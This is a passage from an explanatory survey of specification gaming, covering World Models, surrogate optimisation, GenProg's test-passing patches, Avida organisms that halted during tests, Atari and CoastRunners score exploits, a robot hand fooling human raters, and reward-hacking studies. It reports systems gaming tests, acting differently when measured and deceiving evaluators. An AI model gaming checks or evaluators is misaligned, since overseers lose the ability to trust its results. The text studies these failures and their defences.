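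Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the case in *AI Finds A Way*, which collects 26 anecdotes from across machine learning. They place it among examples of systems that broke the intended constraints of their training environment.

Ha and Schmidhuber's main remedy was to make the substitute game more random. The second network does not predict a single next picture. For each of the 64 numbers it predicts a mixture of several bell curves, each with a probability, and the program draws the next value from that mixture. A setting called the temperature, τ, changes the draw. It multiplies the width of each bell curve by √τ and changes the probabilities to

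pₖ(τ) = pₖ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

where pₖ is the probability the network gave to the k-th curve. At τ = 1 nothing changes. Lower temperatures favour whatever was already most likely, and higher ones make the alternatives more even.

As a simplified example, suppose the network gives a probability of 20 per cent to a picture with a fireball and 80 per cent to one without. At τ = 1.3 the chance of a fireball rises to about 26 per cent. At τ = 0.5 it falls to 6 per cent, and at τ = 0.1 to about one in a million. Even if the choice arose at every one of 2,100 steps, a fireball would appear in only about one game in 500.

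Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 games of real Doom. The table gives the average number of steps survived, with the spread between games after the ± sign.

| Temperature τ | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
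| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random player | – | 210 ± 108 |

The two controllers that scored highest in the learned model were the two worst in the real game. Someone who saw only the middle column would have chosen a temperature of 0.1 and obtained a controller no better than random play. (*World Models* describes it as worse than random, but the difference of 17 steps is small for 100 games.) At a temperature of 1.15, the controller survived longer in real Doom than in the model it had trained in, so the noisy model was apparently harder than the original game.

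At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters failed to shoot no matter what the player did, so a controller needed no special movement to score 2,086. That score therefore reflects a broken model more than an exploit. Randomness also reduces a separate problem, the movements that made fireballs fade, because these work only if the model responds to them reliably. When the program draws each new picture from a wider range, some fireballs form anyway, and a controller that has learned only to prevent them soon dies. Dodging works against any fireball, so it remains useful in both the noisy model and the real game.

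This resembles the way an evolution strategy adds noise to its parameters, which lowers narrow peaks in the score, except that here the noise is in the environment. The noise does not make the model more accurate, and too much of it prevents learning, as the lower score at 1.30 suggests. Finding the best temperature also required tests in the real game. The table reports only one controller per temperature, which is not enough to establish that 1.15 is generally better than 1.00, but the drop in score below 1.00 is far too large to be luck in the test games.

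The networks in the learned game were differentiable, so Ha and Schmidhuber could have trained the controller with gradients through the model. They chose CMA-ES because the controller was small. We therefore cannot tell from their experiment whether a gradient-based learner would have found the same trick.

### False optima in surrogate models

Engineers use learned models in much the same way when a simulation is slow. If one run takes ten hours, a search as large as Karl Sims's, with 300 candidates for 100 generations, would take about 34 years on one machine. In surrogate-assisted optimisation, the engineer simulates perhaps a hundred designs, fits a surrogate model to the results, and runs an evolutionary algorithm that uses the surrogate to score new designs. Each score can take milliseconds, so the search can still be as large as Sims's.

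The danger is a *false optimum*, a design that scores high on the surrogate but poorly in the simulation. Suppose a design has a single parameter x, and the simulation has returned scores of 0, 1 and 3 at x = 0, 1 and 2. An engineer chooses a parabola as the surrogate, and x(x + 1)/2 fits all three scores exactly. If x can go up to 10, the surrogate's best design is x = 10, with a predicted score of 55. The simulation has returned no scores beyond x = 2, so that prediction depends on the engineer's choice of curve.

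False optima also arise among designs close to the data, because any surrogate has some error and the search picks the designs whose scores the surrogate overestimates most. If 1,000 designs all have a true score of 0, and the surrogate's errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the highest prediction will be about 3.2 on average. With a million designs, it will be about 4.9. The surrogate is equally accurate in both cases, but the larger search has more errors to choose from, so its winner's score is overestimated by more. Real errors are not independent, since similar designs get similar errors, but a larger search still increases the overestimate.

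The basic defence is to run the promising designs through the true simulation and add the results to the data. In the example, suppose the simulation returns 1 at x = 10. The simplest curve through all four points is now a cubic, with its peak at about x = 6.7 and a predicted score of 12.3. This removes the first false optimum, but the new peak lies in a gap between the data points and may be a second, less extreme one. Simulating x = 6.7 would show whether it is. Each round requires another simulation but improves the surrogate in the regions the search moves towards. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a similar cycle for harder tasks, in which the controller plays the real game, the recordings improve the learned model, and training continues in the improved model.

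Re-evaluating a design in the true simulation only helps if that simulation is accurate for the design. Re-evaluation would have missed Feldt's overflow, because the simulator itself scored the bad programs highly. It would also have missed Punch's superimposed atoms. A learned evaluator, such as a language model that grades answers, has the same weakness if nothing more reliable checks what it scores highest.

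Bayesian optimisation uses a surrogate that also estimates its own uncertainty. For each design x, the usual choice, a Gaussian process, gives a predicted score μ and a standard deviation s, which is small near the simulated designs and grows away from them. One common rule then simulates the design with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far, f*:

EI = (μ − f*) Φ(z) + s φ(z), with z = (μ − f*)/s

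Φ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and φ is the height of the bell curve at z.

Suppose the best score so far is 10. Design A has a predicted score of 10.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and design B has a predicted score of 9 with a standard deviation of 3. The expected improvement is about 0.50 for A and 0.76 for B, so the method simulates B, even though B will probably score below the current best. B ranks higher because greater uncertainty raises expected improvement. This is reasonable while simulations remain, because a wrong guess uses one run and the result corrects the surrogate.

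This rule is a bad way to choose a design to build without further tests. For that, the engineer wants an *uncertainty penalty*, such as ranking designs on μ − s, which gives A a score of 10.3 and B only 6. The same penalty would discourage a controller from straying into parts of a learned game that the recordings did not cover. The penalty depends on accurate uncertainty estimates from the surrogate. If the score varies less smoothly than the surrogate's design assumes, its predictions in the gaps between its data will be wrong even though its estimated uncertainty there is low.

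A *trust region* limits the damage without relying on those estimates. The search may move only within a set distance of the best design it has simulated, and the method then compares the improvement it obtained with the improvement the surrogate predicted:

ρ = (actual improvement) / (predicted improvement)

With the parabola and no trust region, the predicted improvement from jumping from x = 2 to x = 10 was 52 and the actual improvement was −2, so ρ is about −0.04. With a trust region extending 1 on either side of x = 2, the best candidate would have been x = 3, with a predicted score of 6. If the simulation returned 5 there, ρ would be 2/3, and the method would accept the step and continue from x = 3. A common scheme widens the region when ρ is close to 1 and shrinks it when ρ is small or negative.

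Restricting the search to a trust region keeps it where the surrogate has recently been accurate, but the search then progresses more slowly and tends to settle on a nearby peak when a better one lies further away. Some methods therefore run several trust regions from different starting designs and give more simulations to those that are improving.

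## Programs and digital organisms that learned to pass the test

A test suite checks a program's results on a limited set of inputs, so a search that maximises the number of passed tests gets no information about anything else the program does. GenProg, which Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues introduced in 2009, uses this kind of search to repair faulty software. It produced several well-known exploits, and because its developers released its patches, other researchers could later count how many were correct.

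### How GenProg repairs a program

The user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests. The program already passes most of them, which record behaviour that a repair should keep, and fails at least one, which demonstrates the bug. Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010), in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, describe a version that edits the low-level instructions a compiler produces:

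1. **Locate.** It records which instructions each test executes and concentrates its changes on those that the failing test uses.
2. **Mutate.** It deletes an instruction, copies one to a new place, or swaps two.
3. **Recombine.** It sometimes joins the first part of one candidate to the last part of another.
4. **Evaluate.** It builds each candidate and runs all the tests. The score is a weighted sum of the tests passed, in which the test for the bug usually counts for more. A candidate that cannot be built scores 0.
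5. **Repeat.** The best candidates become parents, as in any genetic algorithm, until one passes every test or the search reaches its limit.

One of their examples computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b, by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger until b is 0. If a starts at 0, the program correctly prints b but then enters the loop anyway. Subtracting 0 changes nothing, so the loop never ends. GenProg can repair this without writing new code, for instance by copying the program's return statement to just after the line that prints b.

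Suppose there are five ordinary tests worth 1 point each and one test for the bug worth 10. The faulty program scores 5. A true repair scores 15, but so does a candidate that merely passes all six tests. Most of the programs that Schulte and colleagues repaired had about six tests, and the longest program, a tool for formatting source code, had more than 15,000 instructions. Schulte and colleagues warned that a repair could damage behaviour the tests did not cover, although they had not found this to be a problem in practice.

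### Tests that a useless program could pass

Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, listed cases in which automated repair passed the tests without fixing the program. In one, MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried the repair tool GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in sorted order. GenProg's repair always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The tests also needed to check that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

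In another project, the evaluator compared each candidate program's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. Lehman and colleagues report that after several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores although they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the text files, and the comparison code gave full marks when they were missing, so every other candidate then got full marks too.

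Mutated instructions can do almost anything, so Schulte and colleagues ran their candidate programs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that protects the real one. The virtual machine does not protect files stored inside it, so the evaluator has to keep the correct answers where candidates cannot write, and treat a missing file as a failure.

GenProg's developers also limited the processor time a candidate could use, to stop programs stuck in endless loops. Some candidates slept forever, using almost no processor time and so never reaching the limit. Limiting elapsed time prevents this, and Schulte and colleagues used a limit of eight seconds. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg produced working repairs in all three projects after the researchers changed the scoring or forbade certain behaviour.

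GenProg produced these candidates only by randomly deleting, copying and rearranging code that the program already contained. In each case, an edit deleted a file or suspended the program, and the evaluator did not penalise it.

Weimer also described a web server with a security hole in its code for receiving data from users. None of its five tests sent data, and GenProg removed the feature. With a sixth test that used the feature, GenProg produced a good repair. He suggested checking, for each test in future suites, whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass it. For example, an empty program would pass a test that only checks that the output lacks some forbidden text.

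### How many accepted patches were correct

*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt et al., 2012) reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long et al., 2015) re-examined those patches, along with patches from two related systems. It called a patch *plausible* if the patched program produced the right output for every input in the test suite, and *correct* if the patch repaired the defect.

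| System | How it searches | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible, but equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | genetic programming | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | random search | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | deterministic search | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

Some correct patches are also deletions, so the last two columns can overlap. GenProg's five correct patches covered only 2 of the 105 defects. Qi and colleagues also report that 36 of the 105 were deliberate changes by the developers to what the program did, not bugs.

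Nearly three-quarters of GenProg's accepted patches failed on the same inputs used to accept them, because the evaluator had not checked the outputs properly. For libtiff, an image-processing library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the conventional signal for success. This let through 137 wrong patches. For the programming language PHP, the program under repair was the interpreter, and the developers' test script was written in PHP, so each candidate interpreter ran the script that tested it. A badly broken interpreter could crash the script, and GenProg's evaluator discarded the part of the exit code that recorded the crash. Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches were plausible.

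Qi and colleagues judged correctness by studying each plausible patch in the context of its program. For every patch they rejected, they wrote a new test that exposed the fault. They also compared the patches with the developers' fixes, and found that every patch they considered correct behaved the same way as the developers' version. These judgements required some expertise, but other researchers can run the published tests.

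Most of the wrong patches removed functionality. Typically, one test exposed a defect in a feature that no other test used, so a patch that removed the feature passed every test. One libtiff patch removed a faulty check for integer overflow, which restored an old vulnerability that let attackers run their own code. To see how much the more elaborate searches contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

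In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also published in 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the problem without relying on anyone's judgement of a patch. They collected 998 faulty versions of six short programs that students had written for a programming course. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the specification, and a tool generated most of the other from a correct solution. GenProg used the instructor's tests to repair the programs, and the researchers judged the results with the other suite.

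GenProg found at least one patch for 466 of the 778 programs that failed some of the instructor's tests. Its patches passed a median of 75.0 per cent of the held-out tests and a mean of 68.7 per cent. Random search did about as well, with the same median and a mean of 72.1 per cent. When a program had passed most of its tests before the repair, the patches broke held-out tests at least as often as they fixed them.

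These percentages measure how many held-out tests the patches passed, not how many patches were correct. A patch that passes nine of ten tests counts as 90 per cent here, but Qi and colleagues would have counted it as wrong. The programs were also tiny (the instructor's solutions had 13 to 24 lines). Still, both studies found that patches often passed the tests without repairing the program, and that this happened with random search as well as evolution. The students' own fixes overfitted the instructor's tests too, and neither tool overfitted significantly less than the students did.

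### Why better tests did not produce correct patches

Weak tests were not the whole problem. The sixth test led to a good repair for the web server, but stronger tests did not have that effect when Qi and colleagues tried them on other defects. They corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced no patches.

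One possible reason is that GenProg could not express the right repairs. The later system SPR searched a set of patches that included correct ones for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could express correct patches for only three of those. Another is that most defects had a single failing test. The faulty program already passed all the others, so no intermediate score showed that a candidate was getting closer to a repair. Qi and colleagues say there is "no smooth gradient", meaning graded scores rather than derivatives. Without such scores, a genetic search can do little better than random search, and the random search RSRepair reportedly needed fewer trials than GenProg.

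*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) reports that wrong patches that pass the tests are more common than correct ones, so a search that stops at the first passing patch will usually stop at a wrong one. The paper concludes that systems no better than random search need information beyond the test suite. Generating extra tests automatically has had limited success. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) tried two ways of doing this on 224 bugs in Java programs. The new tests could change the patch but were not effective at turning a wrong patch into a correct one.

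Judging patches by hand is slow. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015), which tested Java versions of GenProg and Kali, only one person assessed each patch because the work was so tedious. According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), several groups generated new inputs after the 2015 studies to filter out overfitted patches, and others trained models to predict from a patch's code whether it was correct.

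The problem was still under discussion in 2025, when a conference talk revisited Qi and colleagues' study. The talk's abstract, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-validate Patch Generation Systems*, warns that relying solely on test results can hide fundamental flaws, but it does not estimate how often current tools overfit. The 2015 figures would be a poor guide to tools in 2026, because they describe systems that could only rearrange existing code, whereas newer ones often use language models to write patches.

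### Organisms that stopped copying during a test

Charles Ofria encountered a related problem in Avida, a simulated world of digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. When an organism performs certain tasks with numbers it receives as input, the system executes its code faster, so it can copy itself faster.

Lehman and colleagues explain that Ofria was studying how organisms adapt to high mutation rates. He wanted to observe how they became robust to harmful mutations without also getting faster at copying themselves, so he tried to remove every beneficial mutation. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

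Copying rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria had planned, and then began to rise. He discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so the test measured no improvement. In the normal environment, where the inputs varied, they performed the tasks and copied faster than their ancestors.

This can happen through two ordinary mutations. The first makes an organism halt when it receives a particular number. If the test uses that number, the mutant looks slow and survives. The number seldom appears elsewhere, so the mutation does little harm. A later mutation speeds up copying, but the organism still halts during the test, so its faster copying goes undetected. The test deletes the fast copiers it detects, so only those it cannot detect remain. Lehman and colleagues describe the organisms as "playing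 dead", which suggests a motive, but the mechanism does not require the organisms to have a goal or any representation of being tested.

Ofria next drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates continued to rise, because organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. Suppose an organism performs a task with probability p, and the test detects the improvement only if it does so. It escapes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability

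(1 − p)ⁿ

An organism that performs the task half the time has a 50 per cent chance of escaping one test but only about a 0.1 per cent chance of escaping all ten if it is tested ten times. One that performs the task one time in a hundred has about a 90 per cent chance of escaping ten tests and about a 37 per cent chance of escaping a hundred.

Organisms that perform the task less often also benefit less from it. A rough measure of the balance between benefit and risk is the probability that an organism escapes all n tests and then performs the task on a given later occasion. This is p(1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that it performs the task on any one occasion, and it is greatest when p = 1/(n + 1). With one test, the best value of p is one half, the example Lehman and colleagues give. With ten tests it is one in eleven, and the maximum of the measure falls from 0.25 to about 0.035.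 In this simplified model, repeated testing reduces the strategy's advantage and favours organisms that perform the task less often, but it never removes the advantage entirely.

The tests also have to be independent. If an organism performed the task only when its first input was odd, ten tests with the same even number as the first input would be no better than one.

Ofria eventually solved the problem by no longer relying on a separate test. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. An organism can benefit from a task only by copying faster, which the system now measured directly. Comparing each organism with its ancestors, not just its parent, may also have caught small gains that accumulated over generations. A 1 per cent increase might be hard to detect, but seventy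 successive increases of that size would double the copying rate.

### Networks that predicted the order of food

A flaw in the test data can have the same effect even when nothing is filtered out. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to study catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier knowledge as it learns something new. They evolved networks whose connections could change during an individual's lifetime. Each network encountered several objects repeatedly, and was rewarded for eating food and punished for eating poison. The researchers changed which objects were edible in every generation so that evolution could not build the answers into the networks.

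According to Lehman and colleagues, some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of the information about the objects. They could not have been learning which objects were poisonous. The experiment had always presented food and poison alternately, and the networks based each choice on the reverse of their last reward, so they ate one item and skipped the next. This rule needs no information about the objects, so the precaution of changing which ones were edible had no effect on it, however often they changed.

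Ellefsen and colleagues solved the problem by randomising the order. If each item is drawn independently, with equal chances of food and poison, the alternating rule is right only half the time. Shuffling a short list with equal numbers of each is less effective. After one food item in a list of five foods and five poisons, five of the nine remaining items are poison, so the alternating rule is right about 56 per cent of the time. With two of each, it is right two-thirds of the time.

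### Hidden and randomised tests as a defence

The same formula applies to catching faulty programs with random tests. If a patch fails on a fraction f of all inputs, it passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. A patch that always returns an empty list would fail almost at once. A patch that breaks a feature used by one input in a thousand would pass a hundred random tests about 90 per cent of the time. Detecting it with 95 per cent probability would take about 3,000 tests.

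As with surrogate models, a larger search is more likely to find errors that the evaluation misses. A patch that fails on 10 per cent of inputs has about a 0.5 per cent chance of passing 50 random tests. If the search tries 1,000 different patches of this quality, about five will pass on average and be kept. Fresh tests after the search would catch most of these faulty patches, as long as nobody uses the results to guide another search.

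A search can overfit to tests whose contents are hidden if it still receives the score. The students in Smith and colleagues' study never saw the instructor's tests. They learned only how many their program had passed, but they could submit as often as they liked before the deadline, and their programs overfitted. A gradient-free optimiser works from the same kind of information. Smith and colleagues could detect the overfitting because neither the students nor the repair tools received any results from the second suite during the repair.

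New tests also need correct answers to compare with. Smith and colleagues had the instructor's solution to each assignment, but a large program with an unknown bug rarely has a correct version available. Weimer noted that software could already generate inputs that exercise most of a program, but that deciding what the program should do with them was much harder. If the correct output is unknown, an automatic test may detect little more than a crash, and a repair that deletes the crashing code would pass it.

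## A scoring bug in an Atari game, and gradient-trained agents in similar games

Researchers who train agents on commercial video games usually use the game's scoring unchanged. In 2018, three researchers at the University of Freiburg used an evolution strategy to train networks on eight Atari games. In one of them, Q\*bert, the search found a bug worth nearly a million points. Agents trained by gradient-based reinforcement learning have found comparable flaws in other games. Their training software differentiates the policy but not the game.

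### The canonical evolution strategy

OpenAI reported good Atari results with an evolution strategy in 2017. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) asked whether those results depended on the refinements in OpenAI's variant. That variant tries each random perturbation twice, once added to the centre and once subtracted. It ranks all the candidates by score, estimates a gradient from the ranks, and passes the estimate to an optimiser of the kind used to train neural networks.

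The canonical strategy, which dates from the 1970s, omits most of this. It samples λ candidates around the centre θ, sorts them by score, and moves the centre using only the best μ:

θ ← θ + σ · Σ wᵢ εᵢ

Here εᵢ is the perturbation of the candidate ranked i-th, σ again sets the scatter, and the sum runs from 1 to μ. The weights are

wᵢ = [ln(μ + ½) − ln i] / Σⱼ [ln(μ + ½) − ln j]

Chrabaszcz and colleagues used 798 candidates per round and set μ to 50. With these values, the best candidate gets about 8.2 per cent of the weight, the 25th about 1.5 per cent and the 50th about 0.02 per cent. The 748 candidates ranked below the 50th get none.

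Because only the candidates' ranking counts, the top candidate gets the same weight whether it beats the runner-up by one point or a million. However many points a bug gives, the centre moves only a small way towards the candidate that found it, so the exploit becomes established only if later candidates trigger it too.

Each candidate was a network with about 1.7 million parameters. It received the last four processed screen images, each 84 by 84 pixels, and always chose the action with the highest output. Each candidate played one game of up to 25,000 decisions. The game continued after a death so that the search could find strategies that spanned several lives. Each training run used 400 processors for ten hours. A thousand updates would have required 798,000 games.

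Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran each algorithm three times on each game and paired the runs by rank. They used their own implementation of OpenAI's variant because OpenAI had not released its Atari code. The canonical strategy did significantly better in 9 of the 24 pairs and significantly worse in 7, so the refinements gave no clear advantage overall.

### Two exploits in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player hops between cubes to change their colours while avoiding enemies, and finishes a level by changing them all. One evolved agent collected some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. Instead, it repeatedly waited until an enemy was beside it and jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed and died.

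Accounts differ on why the agent could keep going. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent lost a life with each jump, but that killing the enemy earned enough points to gain an extra one. Lehman and colleagues describe a known bug in which the game did not count the jump as a lost life. In the first account, the game worked as designed and the mistake was to use its score as the objective, while in the second the game was faulty. Ending each training game at the first lost life would have removed the exploit only if the first account is right, and it would also have ruled out any legitimate strategy that spans several lives.

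The other exploit depended on a bug that nobody had reported. The agent completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the second level, but the platforms blinked and the score rose quickly, reaching nearly a million by the time limit. The game's counter stops at 99,999, so it must have rolled over several times. The agent could not trigger the bug reliably, and 22 of its 30 test games ended with low scores.

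The table shows the average score of each Q\*bert run over 30 test games, with the spread between games after the ± sign.

| | OpenAI's variant | Canonical strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Best run | 12,775 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 |
| Second run | 5,075 ± 0 | 16,673 ± 6 |
| Third run | 4,300 ± 0 | 5,137 ± 4,094 |

Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not say how many runs found either exploit. The best canonical run fits their description of the blinking platforms, since 8 games at about 975,000 points and 22 at a few thousand would give roughly its average and spread. The other five averages show no sign of the same bug. Three runs of each strategy are far too few to conclude that the canonical one was more likely to find it.

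According to Lehman and colleagues, the bug raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. But *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017), published four months before *Back to Basics*, lists a score of 572,510 for one of its own algorithms, a network trained with gradients. It also lists 23,784 for an established algorithm, which may be the source of the lower figure. Another version of the gradient-trained algorithm scored only 26,646. A gap that large could mean that the higher-scoring version had found a bug, possibly this one, but the table gives only scores, so this is a guess.

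Lehman and colleagues add that even the game's original developers did not know of the bug, although they had worked on a different version. Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original, was more cautious in the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*. He thought the behaviour did not look right, but he did not know the Atari version's code and doubted that the arcade machine would do the same.

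A counter that rolls over can also penalise a good player. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes Go-Explore, a method that returns to promising places in a game and explores from there. In Montezuma's Revenge, the score rolls over when it passes a million, and the software that connects agents to Atari games counted this as a loss of a million points. No earlier algorithm had scored highly enough to reveal the fault. The researchers patched it, and Go-Explore then beat the human world record of 1.2 million.

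### Collecting points without finishing

Gradient-trained agents have also learned to die on purpose to score more points. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes a known exploit in the Atari game Road Runner, in which the player flees from a coyote and eats birdseed. Dying at a precise moment makes the player repeat part of the first level. Agents trained by deep reinforcement learning learned to do this because they scored more on the first level than on the second, which takes a long time to master.

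The researchers tried to prevent such deaths with a second network, the Blocker, which learned from examples to recognise and block fatal actions. But the Blocker is another evaluator that may have gaps. The researchers warn that an agent exploring at random may find ways to die that look unlike the examples, and so learn a new version of the exploit.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a better-known case, the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course, although most people would say the goal is to finish quickly. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect racing ability. Its agent instead found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way,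 yet scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

A made-up example shows why circling can score more than racing. Suppose the course has 60 targets of equal value, and a boat circling in the lagoon can hit three of them every ten seconds. After 200 seconds, it has as many points as a boat that hit every target on the course once, and it can keep scoring. The short loop is worth more than the race because targets both give points and reappear, though neither rule is a problem by itself.

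OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, asking people to judge the agent's behaviour, or transferring a common-sense idea of the goal from other racing games. It did not report trying any of these on CoastRunners. Agents can exploit human judgement too. Dharna and colleagues recount a later experiment in which people watched video clips of a robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues to help people judge depth.

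Agents in the strategy game StarCraft II found another way to earn points repeatedly. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. The designers rewarded the agents for removing health and shield points from enemy units. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned not to kill certain enemies whose shields regenerate, but to let the shields recover and then shoot them down again.

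According to *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter version of this benchmark, the software divides the damage the agents deal by the enemies' total health and shields, plus any bonuses, and multiplies by 20, so a complete victory should earn 20 points. Ignoring bonuses, suppose the only enemy has 100 health points and 50 shield points. Each time its shield grows back and the agents remove it again, they gain another 50/150 × 20, or about 6.7 points. A total above 20 would therefore be a warning sign, although shields also regenerate somewhat in ordinary fights.

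### Faults in the physics and in the surrounding software

Other exploits used bugs unrelated to scoring. In NERO, a 2005 video game, robots evolved while people played, and players could put up walls to teach them to go around obstacles. Lehman and colleagues report that during development the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the commercial game engine. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots went around the walls.

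In a hide-and-seek game that Baker and colleagues built in the MuJoCo physics engine, agents trained by reinforcement learning got past walls in a similar way. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) reports that after about 25 million rounds, the hiders learned to build shelters from movable objects. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. Later, the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place. The seekers then brought a box to a locked ramp, used the ramp to climb onto the box, and "surfed" on it to the shelter.

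The simulated agents moved by applying a force directly to their own bodies, whether or not they were touching the ground, so a seeker on top of a box could move itself and take the box along. A person standing on a crate cannot slide it steadily across the floor by pushing on it, because they would have to push against something outside the crate.

Dharna and colleagues describe two more exploits, both by the hiders. The hiders removed ramps from the game by pushing them into a corner at the right angle, which forced them through the wall. This exploited an error in how the simulator handled contact, as Karl Sims's jumping creatures had done in a different simulator. In an earlier version with no outer boundary, the hiders picked up a wall during their head start and ran away behind it indefinitely. Baker and colleagues enclosed the play area and penalised agents for leaving it.

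Programs can also win by exploiting the software around a game. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 student competition in which programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose outputs passed through an exponential function, so it could request extremely distant moves. The network learned to make such a move immediately. Its opponents tried to enlarge their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

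The StarCraft agents could exploit a similar flaw. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that in early experiments, rising rewards led the researchers to think training was going well. When they watched the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over their units and fought competently. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer took over.

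These experiments used no reward shaping, so the agents were rewarded for the final result and got no intermediate points for damage. This removed the incentive to let an enemy's shield regenerate, but handing over the units still led to victories, and the reward did not depend on who had done the fighting.

### What the comparison supports

Evolution and reinforcement learning have both produced agents that score points by dying, climb walls by exploiting a fault in the physics, and win by disrupting the software around a game. The gradients used in reinforcement learning did not pass through the games, so these cases show only that exploits do not require an evolutionary algorithm.

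Dharna and colleagues go further, writing that reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms "routinely discover similar exploits". They were describing a simulated humanoid that fell over and moved along on its hips, much as an evolved six-legged robot had walked on its back. The humanoid is weak evidence for their claim, because its training combined policy gradients with quality-diversity search.

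We can't tell from these stories how often either method finds an exploit, because researchers publish surprising failures and rarely count the runs in which nothing odd happened. OpenAI didn't report the algorithm or the number of runs in its account of CoastRunners. The amount of training also differs greatly between the stories. The hide-and-seek seekers, for example, needed about 100 million rounds just to learn to use ramps.

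Unequal training matters because more capable agents may exploit flaws more. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' network size, training time and other aspects of capability. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true objective. If an evolution strategy exploited a game less often than a policy gradient did, it might be because it had learned less.

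Ordinary training choices can hide or expose a flaw in the same game. Researchers sometimes clip rewards in Atari games, which reduces the difference between large and small rewards. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards, and they thought this was why some agents pursued large rewards at the expense of the main task. In Alien, for example, their best agent picked up an item that made it invincible and then waited where new enemies appeared. They contrast evolution strategies with reinforcement learning throughout their discussion, but they trained agents only with two evolution strategies.

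A fair test would give both kinds of learner the same flawed environment, the same reward and comparable training, and count the exploits over many runs. Several studies have some of these features. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) used automatic detectors to look for reward hacking in 15,247 training episodes across 15 environments and five algorithms, but all five were forms of reinforcement learning. *Wuji* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2019) found three previously unknown bugs in commercial games, but its testing tool combined evolution with reinforcement learning. *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018) released trained agents from seven algorithms, two of them evolutionary, so someone could replay the agents and count their exploits.

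Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, trained OpenAI's evolution strategy and PPO, a policy-gradient method, on the same problems. They found that the design of the reward had a strong effect, which differed between the two methods and among forms of reinforcement learning. *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization* (2019) had found that rewards tuned for PPO did not work well for the evolution strategy, and vice versa. Using one reward for both methods could therefore favour one of them, but tuning the reward separately for each would change the flaw that the test was supposed to measure.

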